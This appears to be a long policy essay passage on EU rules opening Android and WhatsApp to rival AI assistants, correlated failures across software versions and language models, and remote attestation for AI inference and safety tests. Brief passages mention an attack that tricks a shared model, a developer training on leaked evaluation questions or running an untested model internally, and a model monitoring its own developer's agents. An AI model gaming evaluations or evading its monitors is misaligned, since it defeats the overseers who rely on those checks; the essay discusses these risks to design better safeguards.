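The decision partly closes the first gap, because users still have to consent and Google can ask the Commission to move live sensor data to the restricted list. The second gap is harder to close, because without the waiver Google could keep a good assistant out by setting an unreasonably hard test. A compulsory one-day wait before the waiver takes effect would thwart most phone scammers, but the decision forbids needlessly cumbersome settings, so Google might need the Commission's agreement to impose one.

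Twelve outside experts signed Google's post. Several work for companies that test or certify products, including DEKRA, Applus+ and SGS, and these companies could gain business from more certification. That is a reason to give the experts' endorsement less weight, though they may still be right about the risks.

Google argues that it should have the final say over certification because it has the best information about threats and is accountable to users. It does have that information, but it could share it with an independent certifier. The case for letting Google make the decision is weaker, because Google benefits whenever a rival to Gemini fails certification.

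### Whether the Commission can police it

Wolters Kluwer doubts that the Commission can supervise the scheme well. Officials can't quickly test whether an assistant is "adequately hardened" against attacks. The final decision also replaced several duties to provide specific APIs with duties to achieve a result. An outside developer can show that an API doesn't work by calling it, but officials may have to run extensive tests to prove that a rival assistant works as well as Gemini.

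Focusing on results makes sense, though, because Android changes every year, and Google could satisfy a duty to provide a particular API while moving Gemini to a better one. The decision requires Google to give rivals any new function of the 11 features at the same time as its own services.

The more serious problem is that outsiders will see less. The draft required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports. The final decision requires a public version only of the final report on each feature, and of the other reports only if the Commission asks. Competitors know best where an interface falls short, and they would check Google's work for free if they could read what it says it has built.

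In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million in two other cases under the Digital Markets Act, according to Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026). Google had by then been subject to the relevant duties for more than two years. Enforcement was faster than the decade or more that Scott Morton says the European and American authorities spent on Google's search business, but it was slow given how quickly AI develops.

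Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing* reported on 29 September that Google had also asked the EU's General Court to annul the Android decision and a second July decision on search data. Google has requested a temporary suspension, but press reports suggest that this concerns only the search data. The court had not ruled on that request by 2 November. The court refused the only previous request by a company for a suspension under the Act. Unless the court decides otherwise, Google must therefore keep preparing Android for 2027.

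### What happened after earlier mandates

No rival has used the new Android features yet, so the best evidence on entry comes from other industries. Open banking rules require banks to share a customer's transaction data with another company if the customer agrees. *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry* (Babina, Bahaj, Buchak and colleagues, 2025) found that 49 countries had adopted such a policy. After adoption, venture capital investment in financial technology start-ups rose by roughly half compared with the trend in countries that had not adopted a policy at the time.

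Governments may have adopted open banking where they already expected start-ups to do well, which would exaggerate the estimated effect. Investment is also not the same as market share. But Babina and colleagues found further support in British data on individual customers and firms, where small businesses used open banking to start borrowing from new lenders. Their model suggests that customers who prefer not to share data may look like worse risks and pay more for credit.

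Under open banking in Britain, a financial regulator decides which companies may connect to the banks' systems, so the banks don't certify their own competitors. If open banking is the precedent for Android, it supports mandates with a neutral certifier better than the arrangement the Commission chose.

Number portability lets customers keep their phone number when they change provider. *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (Park, 2011) examined the prices of American mobile plans around November 2003, when carriers were first required to offer it. Within seven months, average prices had fallen by about 1% for plans with the fewest minutes, 5% for medium plans and 7% for the largest. Other factors may also have pushed prices down, but larger drops for larger plans are what one would expect if heavy users had been the most locked in, or the most worth competing for.

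Number portability was a much simpler mandate, because anyone can tell whether a number has moved to the new provider. A competing assistant can work badly in many ways that are hard to trace to Google. Number portability had only a modest effect on prices, even though every mobile company had to take part and customers already had several good networks to choose from.

The Android decision could open more of the market for assistants to competition, but it might not change the number of frontier developers. A small European company could compete with Gemini on phones by building an assistant on a model it rents from OpenAI or Anthropic, without training a frontier model itself. OpenAI and Anthropic could also offer their own assistants with the same powers.

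The July decision on search data has a similar limit. From January 2027, Google must share anonymised data about searches with other search engines, including AI chatbots that search the web, for a fee based on cost. To qualify, a company must have averaged 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year, so the data may well help established chatbots improve but can't help a start-up reach that threshold.

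### Investment and delayed products

The think tank ITIF (2026) told the Commission that the draft measures would weaken the incentive to innovate and in effect regulate Google like a public utility. Google has to pay for the features and then give rivals free access to them.

Suppose a feature costs €100 million to develop and would earn Google €160 million worldwide if only Gemini could use it, but €90 million if every assistant could. Google wouldn't build it under a worldwide mandate to share it. If the mandate applied only in Europe, and Europe accounted for a fifth of the earnings, Google would earn €128 million elsewhere and €18 million in Europe. The total of €146 million exceeds the cost, so Google would still build the feature. A European mandate is therefore more likely to affect where Google launches a feature than whether it develops one.

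In June 2026 Apple said it would withhold new AI features for Siri in the EU because it couldn't reach an agreement with regulators, according to TechSpot's *The EU is forcing Google to give rival AI assistants the same*. European iPhone users lose useful features, at least for now, and rivals don't gain access to them either. Scott Morton expects Apple to give in before long, because it would otherwise have to sell a worse phone to a very large market. Apple also has an interest in making the law look burdensome, so the delay doesn't show how hard compliance would have been.

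Apple (2026) also opposed the measures for Android, warning of accidental audio recording and other risks to privacy and security. Apple makes a competing operating system and could face similar demands, but accidental recording is a real problem for any phone that listens for several wake words.

Some of the measures' costs are smaller than feared. The measures apply only to what a phone can already do, so manufacturers don't have to add chips. Manufacturers can also still choose which assistant to install first and charge for that position.

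For Android, the likely benefits seem to outweigh the drawbacks if certification works, because the features already exist and Google keeps most of its incentive to improve them. The security risk is harder to judge. A badly secured assistant that emptied thousands of bank accounts could easily do enough harm to cancel a year's benefit from competition, so the terms due in February 2027 matter more than the list of features.

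### AI assistants on WhatsApp

The Commission has used ordinary antitrust law in a dispute over WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service. In October 2025 Meta introduced a policy that barred general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's interface for businesses, which left Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, as the only one on WhatsApp. A shop could still use AI to answer customers' questions, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT as a WhatsApp contact.

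The Commission opened an investigation in December. In March 2026 Meta let the assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee, which the Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called "not economically sustainable for competitors". On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access while the investigation continues (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026).

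The law firm Steptoe explains that the order is based on the EU's ban on abusing a dominant position and on a power to prevent serious and irreparable harm during an investigation. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission would not have to prove dominance or harm in each case. Antitrust law requires it to prove both, at least provisionally, but lets it act against conduct that the Act doesn't list.

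One of Meta's two objections, made in February, is that WhatsApp isn't a key channel for chatbots because people can get them from app stores, websites and other places (AFP, *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots*). This argument is stronger than the similar one about Android. A WhatsApp user can open ChatGPT's own app on the same phone and lose little except convenience, whereas no app can give itself control of the phone. Still, WhatsApp has more than three billion users, and an assistant that appears among a person's chats could easily become the one they use most.

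Meta also complained that some of the world's largest companies would get a free service that ordinary European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This complaint has some force, since free access isn't the only way to prevent exclusion. The Commission could have sought a reasonable fee, but small competitors would have had to wait while it worked out the amount.

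The order lasts until the main investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. The investigation has no deadline. Meta said in June that it would appeal. In the full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's claims that access was unnecessary and that technical pressures justified the ban, as MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports.

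The WhatsApp order came about five months after the ban took effect in January, but the first Android changes are due more than a year after the July decision. The difference is mostly technical, because Meta only had to restore an interface that had worked the year before, while Google has to build new ones. A regulator that acts early can often simply order a company to continue what it was already doing.

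### Platforms and model developers

These laws bind companies as owners of operating systems or messaging services, but mostly not as developers of AI models. Google has to let a rival assistant press buttons on an Android phone, but Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act doesn't require it to sell that rival access to its best Gemini model. On-device models are a partial exception because they come with the operating system. The European banks that wanted Claude Mythos Preview in April could not have used the Act to make Anthropic give them access.

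Macfarlanes notes that in November 2026 the Act still did not expressly list AI assistants and chatbots as a category of service. The Act does cover virtual assistants, and the Commission could try to classify a service like ChatGPT as one. Article 6(7) would then require OpenAI to open the features that ChatGPT controls to other companies' services. The EU could go much further and require OpenAI to supply the model itself. An earlier Wolters Kluwer article argues that using the Act to tackle AI directly would cause more problems than it solves.

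The EU's Digital Markets Act could also affect AI developers through cloud computing, a category of service it already covers. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be designated as gatekeepers, and aimed to finish them in about 12 months. It also began a broader study of whether the Act's rules suit cloud computing. Designation could make it easier for an AI company to move between clouds. It wouldn't increase the supply of chips, and a developer with a binding contract until 2036 might still have to pay for capacity it no longer wanted.

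Britain is taking a smaller step. Its competition authority has drafted rules that would add qualifying AI assistants to the screens that ask Android and Chrome users to choose a search engine. It was still consulting on the rules in November.

### Neutrality rules for model providers

A neutrality rule would require a developer that sells a model through an API to serve app makers on fair and equal terms, including those that compete with its own apps. Brookings favours such a rule, but in the United States it is still only a proposal. It would have made it much harder for Anthropic to cut off the coding tool Windsurf because OpenAI was expected to buy it.

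Equal terms may not be enough to protect rivals. Suppose a developer charges every coding app, including its own, $16 per user per month for its model, and sells its own app for $18. A rival that matches the $18 price and has $4 in other costs loses $2 per user. The developer's app makes the same loss on paper, but its $16 stays within the company. If running the model costs $6, the developer makes $8 per user on its own app. To protect the rival, the regulator would also have to control the gap between the two prices, which is much closer to setting prices.

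The rule would also need to specify how a developer allocates compute during a shortage. The developer could cut all its customers by the same proportion, serve them in order of arrival, or raise its price. If the rule left the choice open, the developer could drop a competitor and blame the shortage. Anthropic gave limited compute as one of its two explanations in the Windsurf case.

Developers would have to keep the right to refuse dangerous users, so a neutrality rule for models with strong hacking abilities would need some form of vetting. A developer that vetted users itself would have the same conflict of interest as Google has on Android. A neutrality rule also wouldn't apply to a developer that didn't sell its model to anyone. The law would have to require that developer to sell, which is hard to justify when the developer has withheld the model because it is dangerous.

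## Several implementations of one standard

A law or a standard can open an interface to many companies, giving customers several vendors to buy from, but those vendors may all use the same software to connect to it. A standard has several implementations only when different teams have each written their own working version of it. Those versions can still all contain the same mistake. They fail independently if, when one version fails on some input, the others are no more likely than usual to fail on it too.

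Browser makers had this problem with Web SQL, a proposed standard for storing data on a user's computer. W3C's *Web SQL Database* (2010) records that work on the standard stopped because everyone interested in implementing it had used the same database program, SQLite. If five browsers had adopted Web SQL, users could have chosen between five vendors, but a bug in SQLite could have affected all five. According to Chrome for Developers' *Deprecating and removing Web SQL*, Firefox never supported Web SQL, and Safari's engine dropped it in 2019.

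### Control of the standard

With several implementations, no single firm controls the standard in practice. If everyone runs the same code, whatever that code does becomes the standard, and its maintainers can change the standard on their own. Sicking (2011), a browser developer, raised this concern in a mailing-list debate about Web SQL. Browsers had to install new versions of SQLite to get security fixes, but SQLite's team did not promise that those versions would accept exactly the same commands. An update could therefore break websites whose owners had no say in its timing. Sicking also didn't want to be tied to SQLite forever in case something better came along.

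Aryeh Gregor argued in the same debate that a second implementation matters much less when the first is in the public domain. Anyone can copy and modify SQLite, and browsers that share it will probably behave more alike than browsers with separately written databases. This is a good answer to the worry that an owner will refuse access or start charging, but a weaker one for a company that can't afford to maintain its own copy. Gregor also accepted that a single implementation stifles innovation in the long run.

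The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has traditionally asked for more than one implementation. *Reducing the Standards Track to Two Maturity Levels* (Housley, Crocker and Burger, 2011) allows a specification to become a full Internet Standard only if at least two independent implementations work together and are widely used. If the technology is patented, it also requires at least two separate, successful uses of the licensing process. This is a direct check on gatekeeping because it shows that the patent's owner has let others use the technology. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a proposed rewrite of the IETF's rules, keeps the demand for "multiple, independent, and interoperable implementations". The draft had reached its working group's last call for comments in July, according to the IETF's *Process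 Document Consolidation (procon)*.

In practice the rule affects few specifications. Companies can start using a specification at an earlier stage, called Proposed Standard, which usually requires no implementation, and Housley and colleagues note that the vast majority never get any further. "Independent" means that the code was written separately, and nobody has to show that the two versions fail on different inputs.

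### The arithmetic of a shared cause

The other reason to want several implementations is that a bug in one doesn't make the others fail. How much this helps depends on how often the implementations fail from a common cause.

Suppose three checkers look for dangerous faults in a system, and each misses 1% of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. But suppose a tenth of each checker's misses come from a shared cause, such as an error in a manual that all three use, and the rest are independent. The shared cause hides 0.1% of faults from all three checkers, which raises the chance of a joint miss to about one in a thousand.

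| | Independent misses | A tenth of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| One checker misses | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| At least two of three miss | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 800 |
| All three miss | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Three checkers are still ten times better than one, but not 10,000 times better. Hiring a fourth would barely help, whereas correcting half the errors in the manual would halve the risk.

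The middle row applies to systems that take a majority vote. A system that accepts any one of several vendors' attestations is worse off than either, because a single bad vendor can defeat it.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Engineers hoped this would make software extremely reliable, assuming that separate teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

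Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

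The shared faults appeared at both universities, so the students had not copied from each other. They had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student checked for only one of these angles.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students replied that the programmers had worked too casually, tested too little and solved too small a problem. Avizienis argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. They also could find no sign that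 the UCLA study cited as contradicting theirs had tested for independence. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, had tested 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and again found that failures were not independent.

The NASA result makes it hard to blame casual programming, although all of these experiments used students. Voting is still useful. In Knight and Leveson's own figures, a single version failed on 0.07% of inputs on average and a group of three failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. They objected to relying on the much larger gain that independence would bring.

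Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't show whether versions fail independently enough for the most critical systems, which need very high reliability. American aviation practice allows such systems about one failure per billion hours, and a single test machine would take more than 100,000 years to run that many hours.

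### The same problem given to AI

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 models from several vendors, and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Using a different vendor or language did not remove the shared faults. The most common mistake was to use the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them.

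Voting again reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. More than half of the single versions' failures came from one very bad program, which two better ones can usually outvote. Nearly all the failures that remained after voting were shared between versions. The figures are consistent with 18 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. A group of three fails on those inputs if it contains at least two of the 18, as about 31.3% of possible groups do, and 31.3% of 419 is 131.

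### Ethereum's clients

Ethereum is a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. Computers called validators vote on each addition, which becomes final once validators holding two-thirds of the voting weight agree. A validator can run any of several programs, called clients, that different teams have written to the same specification.

On 4 December 2025 a bug disabled nearly all the computers running one of these clients, Prysm. *Mainnet postmortems*, by the Prysm team at Offchain Labs, explains that out-of-date votes from other computers made Prysm repeatedly rebuild old versions of the record until it ran out of resources. The network missed 248 of 1,344 scheduled additions over about four and a half hours, and validators lost about 382 ETH, Ethereum's currency, in rewards. But participation never fell below about 75%, because most validators ran other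 clients. *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always, 2025) confirms that the network never stopped finalising.

The outcome depended on Prysm's share of the network. A faulty client with more than a third of the validators can stop additions from becoming final, and one with more than two-thirds could make a false record final. Eight days later another client, Lighthouse, may have had more than 56% of the network. A Lighthouse failure at that share would have stopped the network from finalising, even with several other clients running.

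In May 2023, old votes overloaded two separately written Ethereum clients, Prysm and Teku. Participation fell as low as 30.7%, and finalisation stopped for about 25 minutes one day and roughly an hour the next. Another client, Lighthouse, kept working because its developers had chosen to discard such votes. Offchain Labs admits that this was the better choice that day, but says it could have caused trouble if the network had split into rival versions of the record. The network benefited from the teams' different design decisions, which separately written code doesn't guarantee.

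### When language models make the same mistake

Different companies' language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

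Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A customer who bought both would have got nearly the same mistakes from each.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so part of this agreement might only reflect the questions. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in tests of 38 models by measuring how often the other models gave the same wrong answers. Pairs of models still failed together more often than expected, but the excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing had the least in common. The researchers measured similarity in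 writing by how much space a compression program saved when it stored both models' answers together. This measure could help someone choose a second model, but the researchers have not yet tested whether groups chosen this way perform better.

Asking many models and taking the majority answer can be less accurate than asking one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If 15 voters made independent errors and were each right 75% of the time, their majority would be right on about 98% of questions.

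### Evaluators, assistants and chips

The three independent evaluators in the earlier example, each with a 30% chance of missing a danger, would all miss it only 3% of the time. If they use the same test suite, and a third of each evaluator's misses come from gaps in that suite, the figure rises to 11%. A common suite still saves work and makes results comparable, so evaluators could share one and spend part of their time on their own tests.

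Evaluators who use a model to grade answers can have a similar problem. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging less accurate models overrates them, because it marks their shared mistakes as correct. The effect was larger when the judge and the model it graded came from the same company. METR and Redwood Research therefore had good reason to worry about relying on an OpenAI model to investigate OpenAI's agents. A model from another developer would probably have been a better check, but not a fully independent one.

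Phone users could have a choice of ten assistants from ten vendors that all run on the same rented model. If the model's developer switches it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, all ten assistants stop working unless their vendors have a substitute ready. An attack that tricks the model may also work on several of the assistants, though each vendor can add its own defences.

Chips could have the same weakness. Suppose three chip makers buy the same security component from one supplier, and a customer accepts a result only if chips from two of the makers agree. A single flaw in the component might be enough for an attacker to defeat this check, even though the customer expects an attack to require two separate flaws. The customer can't tell from a chip's brand whether it contains the shared component, so they have to ask who designed the part.

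### What several implementations cost

Shape of Code notes that writing N versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one. Coding agents have made the writing much cheaper, but people still have to test and update each version.

Having several implementations also means more code to secure. Suppose each implementation has a 1% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If everyone uses the same one, there is a 1% chance that everyone is affected. If users are split equally among three, there is about a 3% chance that at least a third of them are affected. The average number of users affected is the same in both cases. Diversity is worth the extra work when a total failure would be much worse than three partial ones, as in a payment network. It is harmful when an attacker needs to break only one implementation to get what they want, for example if each one protects a copy of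 the same model weights.

Versions can also disagree when neither has an obvious bug. The *Launch Interceptor* programs had to compare angles, and two formulas that are equivalent in exact arithmetic sometimes gave different answers after rounding. *Fusaka (EIP-7607) Retrospective* lists a disagreement over checking cryptographic proofs among the problems around Ethereum's December upgrade. Somebody has to decide in advance what happens when versions disagree. When the two programs that controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310 disagreed, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. An AI developer whose evaluators disagree could postpone the release, but a hospital whose security tool stops working may be unable to wait safely.

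A more detailed standard reduces disagreements, but it can make the implementations more alike. Knight and Leveson criticized the UCLA study for this, because its 64-page specification dictated many of the algorithms and intermediate results. Programs written to such a specification are easier to compare, but an error in the specification will probably appear in all of them.

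## How attestation works

A hospital that can choose between several open-weight models and several cloud companies still has to trust the company whose machine it rents. It can't see whether the machine is running the model it asked for or a cheaper one, or whether somebody is copying the patient records it sends. Attestation, the machine's signed evidence about its own hardware and software, lets the hospital check part of this.

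Attestation is much narrower than an audit or a certification because, unlike them, it involves no judgement of the software's quality. A chip produces the evidence automatically in a fraction of a second. If an auditor approved version 4 of a program in March, attestation can show that a machine loaded version 4 this morning.

Attestation also differs from proof of identity. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes SPIFFE, a standard that gives programs cryptographic identities, much as a company gives its employees logins. A server with such an identity can prove that it belongs to a particular cloud company and still be running the wrong model.

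### Trusted execution environments

Companies have long encrypted data stored on disks and sent over networks. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) explains that this protection ends when a model processes a prompt, because the prompt then sits in memory as readable text. Anyone who controls the machine's operating system can copy it.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a chip that isolates a program from the machine's operator and can attest to which program is running. The chip encrypts the program's memory so that neither the operating system nor the software that divides the machine between customers can read it. Early TEEs protected a single process and had little memory, which made them awkward for AI. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

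Homomorphic encryption could in principle hide the data without anyone having to trust a chip, because it lets a computer work on data that stays encrypted throughout. But *OpenPcc* (2026) cites a system that produces only about 0.2 tokens per second this way, so a 300-token answer would take about 25 minutes. TEEs are fast enough for ordinary use, but everyone has to trust the chip's maker.

### The roles

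The usual vocabulary comes from RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. This informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force defines the roles below but does not set a message format, so two systems can both follow it and still be unable to read each other's evidence.

| Role | Task | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
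| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The rented machine |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and reports a result | A verification service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The hospital |
| Endorser | Vouches that the attester can produce honest evidence | The chip makers |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected values | The chip makers and whoever built the approved software |

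One organisation can have several roles. A chip maker may endorse its chips, supply the expected values for their firmware (the software built into the hardware) and run the verification service. The hospital could also run its own verifier.

Evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the "passport" model, the machine sends its evidence directly to the verifier and gets back a signed result that it can show to many relying parties. In the "background-check" model, the machine gives its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to the verifier. A passport saves work when many customers use the same machine, but the result is older each time the machine reuses it.

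### A hospital's rented machine

Suppose a hospital wants an open-weight model to summarise patient records on a rented machine. Its staff have tested and approved one version of the model. They have also built the software that will run it and recorded the software's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file gives a different hash. The encrypted records are already on the machine, but the hospital has kept the key. The hospital uses the background-check model of attestation.

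1. **Challenge.** The hospital sends the machine a random number that nobody has used before. The machine has to include it in the signed evidence, so the operator can't reuse evidence recorded last month, before a change of software.
2. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, each layer of software calculates the hash of the next one before handing over control. The last layer is the program that runs the model. The hospital has written the approved model's hash into this program, which hashes the weights and stops if they don't match.
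3. **A new key pair.** The protected virtual machine generates a public and a private key. The private key never leaves it, and the public key goes into the evidence.
4. **Signature.** The chip signs the measurements, the random number and the public key with a signing key that the operator can't extract.
5. **Certificate chain.** The verifier has to know that the signature comes from a real chip and not from a program imitating one. A certificate from the manufacturer vouches for the chip's signing key, sometimes through one or more intermediate certificates. The chain ends at the manufacturer's root key, which the verifier already holds. The verifier also checks that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any of the certificates.
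6. **Comparison.** The verifier compares the measurements with the expected values. A harmless software update would fail this check just as a malicious change would, so somebody has to supply new expected values with every update.
7. **Result.** The verifier signs a result and sends it to the hospital, which applies its own rules. It might refuse a machine with old firmware, for instance, even if the verifier accepts it.
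8. **Release of the key.** The hospital encrypts the key to the patient records with the public key from step 3 and sends it. Only the virtual machine that produced the evidence can decrypt it.

The last step depends on the third. If the evidence didn't contain the public key, a dishonest operator could forward evidence from a protected machine and have the hospital's key delivered to an unprotected one.

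The same procedure can protect a closed model. If a developer let the hospital run its model on a machine the developer didn't own, the developer would be the relying party and would hold the key to the weights. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a service that releases such keys only after the machine has passed attestation. The hospital could then use the model but not copy it. The developer would still decide who gets a key, just as it can turn away a user with a valid vetting credential.

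### Evidence from the graphics processor

The example so far has assumed a machine with a single chip, but large models do most of their computation on graphics processors (GPUs). *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that the first TEEs covered only the central processor and main memory. If the hospital checked only the central processor, the patient records could pass from protected memory to an unprotected GPU.

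The GPU therefore has to produce its own evidence. NVIDIA builds a private signing key into each of its recent data-centre GPUs at the factory. Intel (2026) describes how its verification service, Intel Trust Authority, handles a machine with an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs. Software on the machine collects evidence from the processor and from the GPU's driver, the program that controls the GPU. Intel's service checks the processor's evidence and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service, which compares the GPU's firmware and driver with NVIDIA's expected values. Intel's service then combines both findings into one signed result. One request can cover up to eight GPUs.

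A GPU's evidence is of little use without the processor's. The GPU relies on the processor's TEE to set up an encrypted channel and manage what passes through it. NVIDIA's check also doesn't cover the model, so a GPU with the right firmware and driver would pass the check no matter which model it was running. In the hospital's case, only the processor's evidence connects the result to the approved weights, through the program measured in step 2.

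Using two verifiers also adds a second point of failure. If NVIDIA's verifier is down, Intel issues no result and the hospital can't release its key. A customer can check the GPU evidence with a local program instead, but that program still needs NVIDIA's expected values and the current status of its certificates.

The protection now slows models only slightly. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports that models on the company's Blackwell GPUs ran at up to 98% of their normal speed with the protection on. That is the manufacturer's best figure. Work sent to the GPU in many small pieces slows down more, because encryption delays each piece. Attestation usually happens once, at start-up, and doesn't slow down individual requests.

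### What a valid result shows

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes attestation for a public agency that uses AI to help score grant applications. An applicant could confirm that the agency had used the declared model and scoring rules on an unaltered application. But, Bicakci writes, "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." Similarly, the hospital's attestation result does not show that its model's output was good.

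| A valid result is good evidence that | It does not show that |
|---|---|
| A genuine chip signed the evidence after the hospital sent its challenge | The chip has no undiscovered flaw, or that it belongs to a particular company |
| The machine loaded the approved code | The code is free of bugs |
| The approved code found the approved weights | The model is accurate or well behaved |
| Only the protected virtual machine can decrypt the hospital's key | The code inside will keep the records to itself |
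| The machine started in the approved state | Nobody has broken into it since |

The last row is easy to overlook. Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine may take its measurements long before it signs them, and that its state can change immediately afterwards. Suppose an attacker gets in through a bug three days after start-up. The hospital can send a new challenge every hour, but if the machine measures software only as it loads, the evidence will still show the approved code.

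Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish compliant devices from authorised ones. A company may want only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The hospital has a similar concern, because someone with physical possession of a genuine machine can attack it in ways a remote intruder can't. If the hospital trusts only machines in a particular provider's data centres, it needs a list of those machines' keys or a separate endorsement from the provider.

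*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes two recent break-ins at small companies that run models inside TEEs. Phala had left the breached server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, attackers exploited flaws in the serving software, including one in code inside the TEE. Attestation can't prevent the second kind of attack, because the approved code itself contains the flaw.

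Attestation identifies the exact code a reviewer needs to read, but the reviewer still has to find the flaws in it. NEAR AI's source code was public, and volunteers spent months comparing it with the attestation evidence and looking for mistakes. By August 2026 they had noticed an unprotected control function in the serving software, but they missed the two flaws that let attackers use it in November. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 audit of a shared component.

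### Attesting a safety test

Attestation could ease developers' fear that outside evaluators will leak their secrets. It could also keep an evaluator's test questions from the developer, which could otherwise train the model on them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running the test inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) that neither side can look into.

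The developer and the evaluator each check the evidence from the trusted execution environment (TEE). The developer then sends it encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends encrypted questions and grading code. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the hashes of the model and the test to the score. When someone later uses the model, another TEE confirms that the weights have the same hash before it answers. The user can therefore check that the evaluator tested the same model, rather than rely on the developer's word.

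Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising, and toxic or manipulative requests. The enclaves had no GPU and limited memory, so they ran the model on CPUs, compressed to 4 bits per weight.

| | Compressed model in the enclave | Compressed model, same number of processor cores, no enclave | Uncompressed model on a GPU |
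|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

The enclave made little difference to the answers. The lower score on general knowledge came mainly from compressing the model and giving it less room for text. The first and last columns differ by only one toxic answer out of 500 prompts.

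At the prices Schnabl and colleagues give, an attested test cost about 48 times as much as one on a GPU. They report an overhead of 21.7 times, but that figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside the enclave, and running the test inside the enclave more than doubled the cost. At the measured speeds, producing a million tokens would take over six days in the enclave and less than an hour and a half on the GPU.

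Most of the overhead came from running without a GPU, and the paper projected that a version with a protected GPU would reduce it to as little as five times. NVIDIA's later measurements suggest that it could now be much smaller. Overhead is therefore no longer a strong objection to attested tests of models that fit on one server.

Other limits would remain even with better hardware. The grading code releases only one overall score, which is enough for a fixed benchmark but not for an evaluator who wants to read the answers and try new tests. When a model is too big for the test machine, the protocol can prove that a compressed version came from the original, but not that the two behave alike, and the general-knowledge scores suggest they may not. A developer could also run a different, untested model for its own staff, and attestations from the public service would not reveal it.

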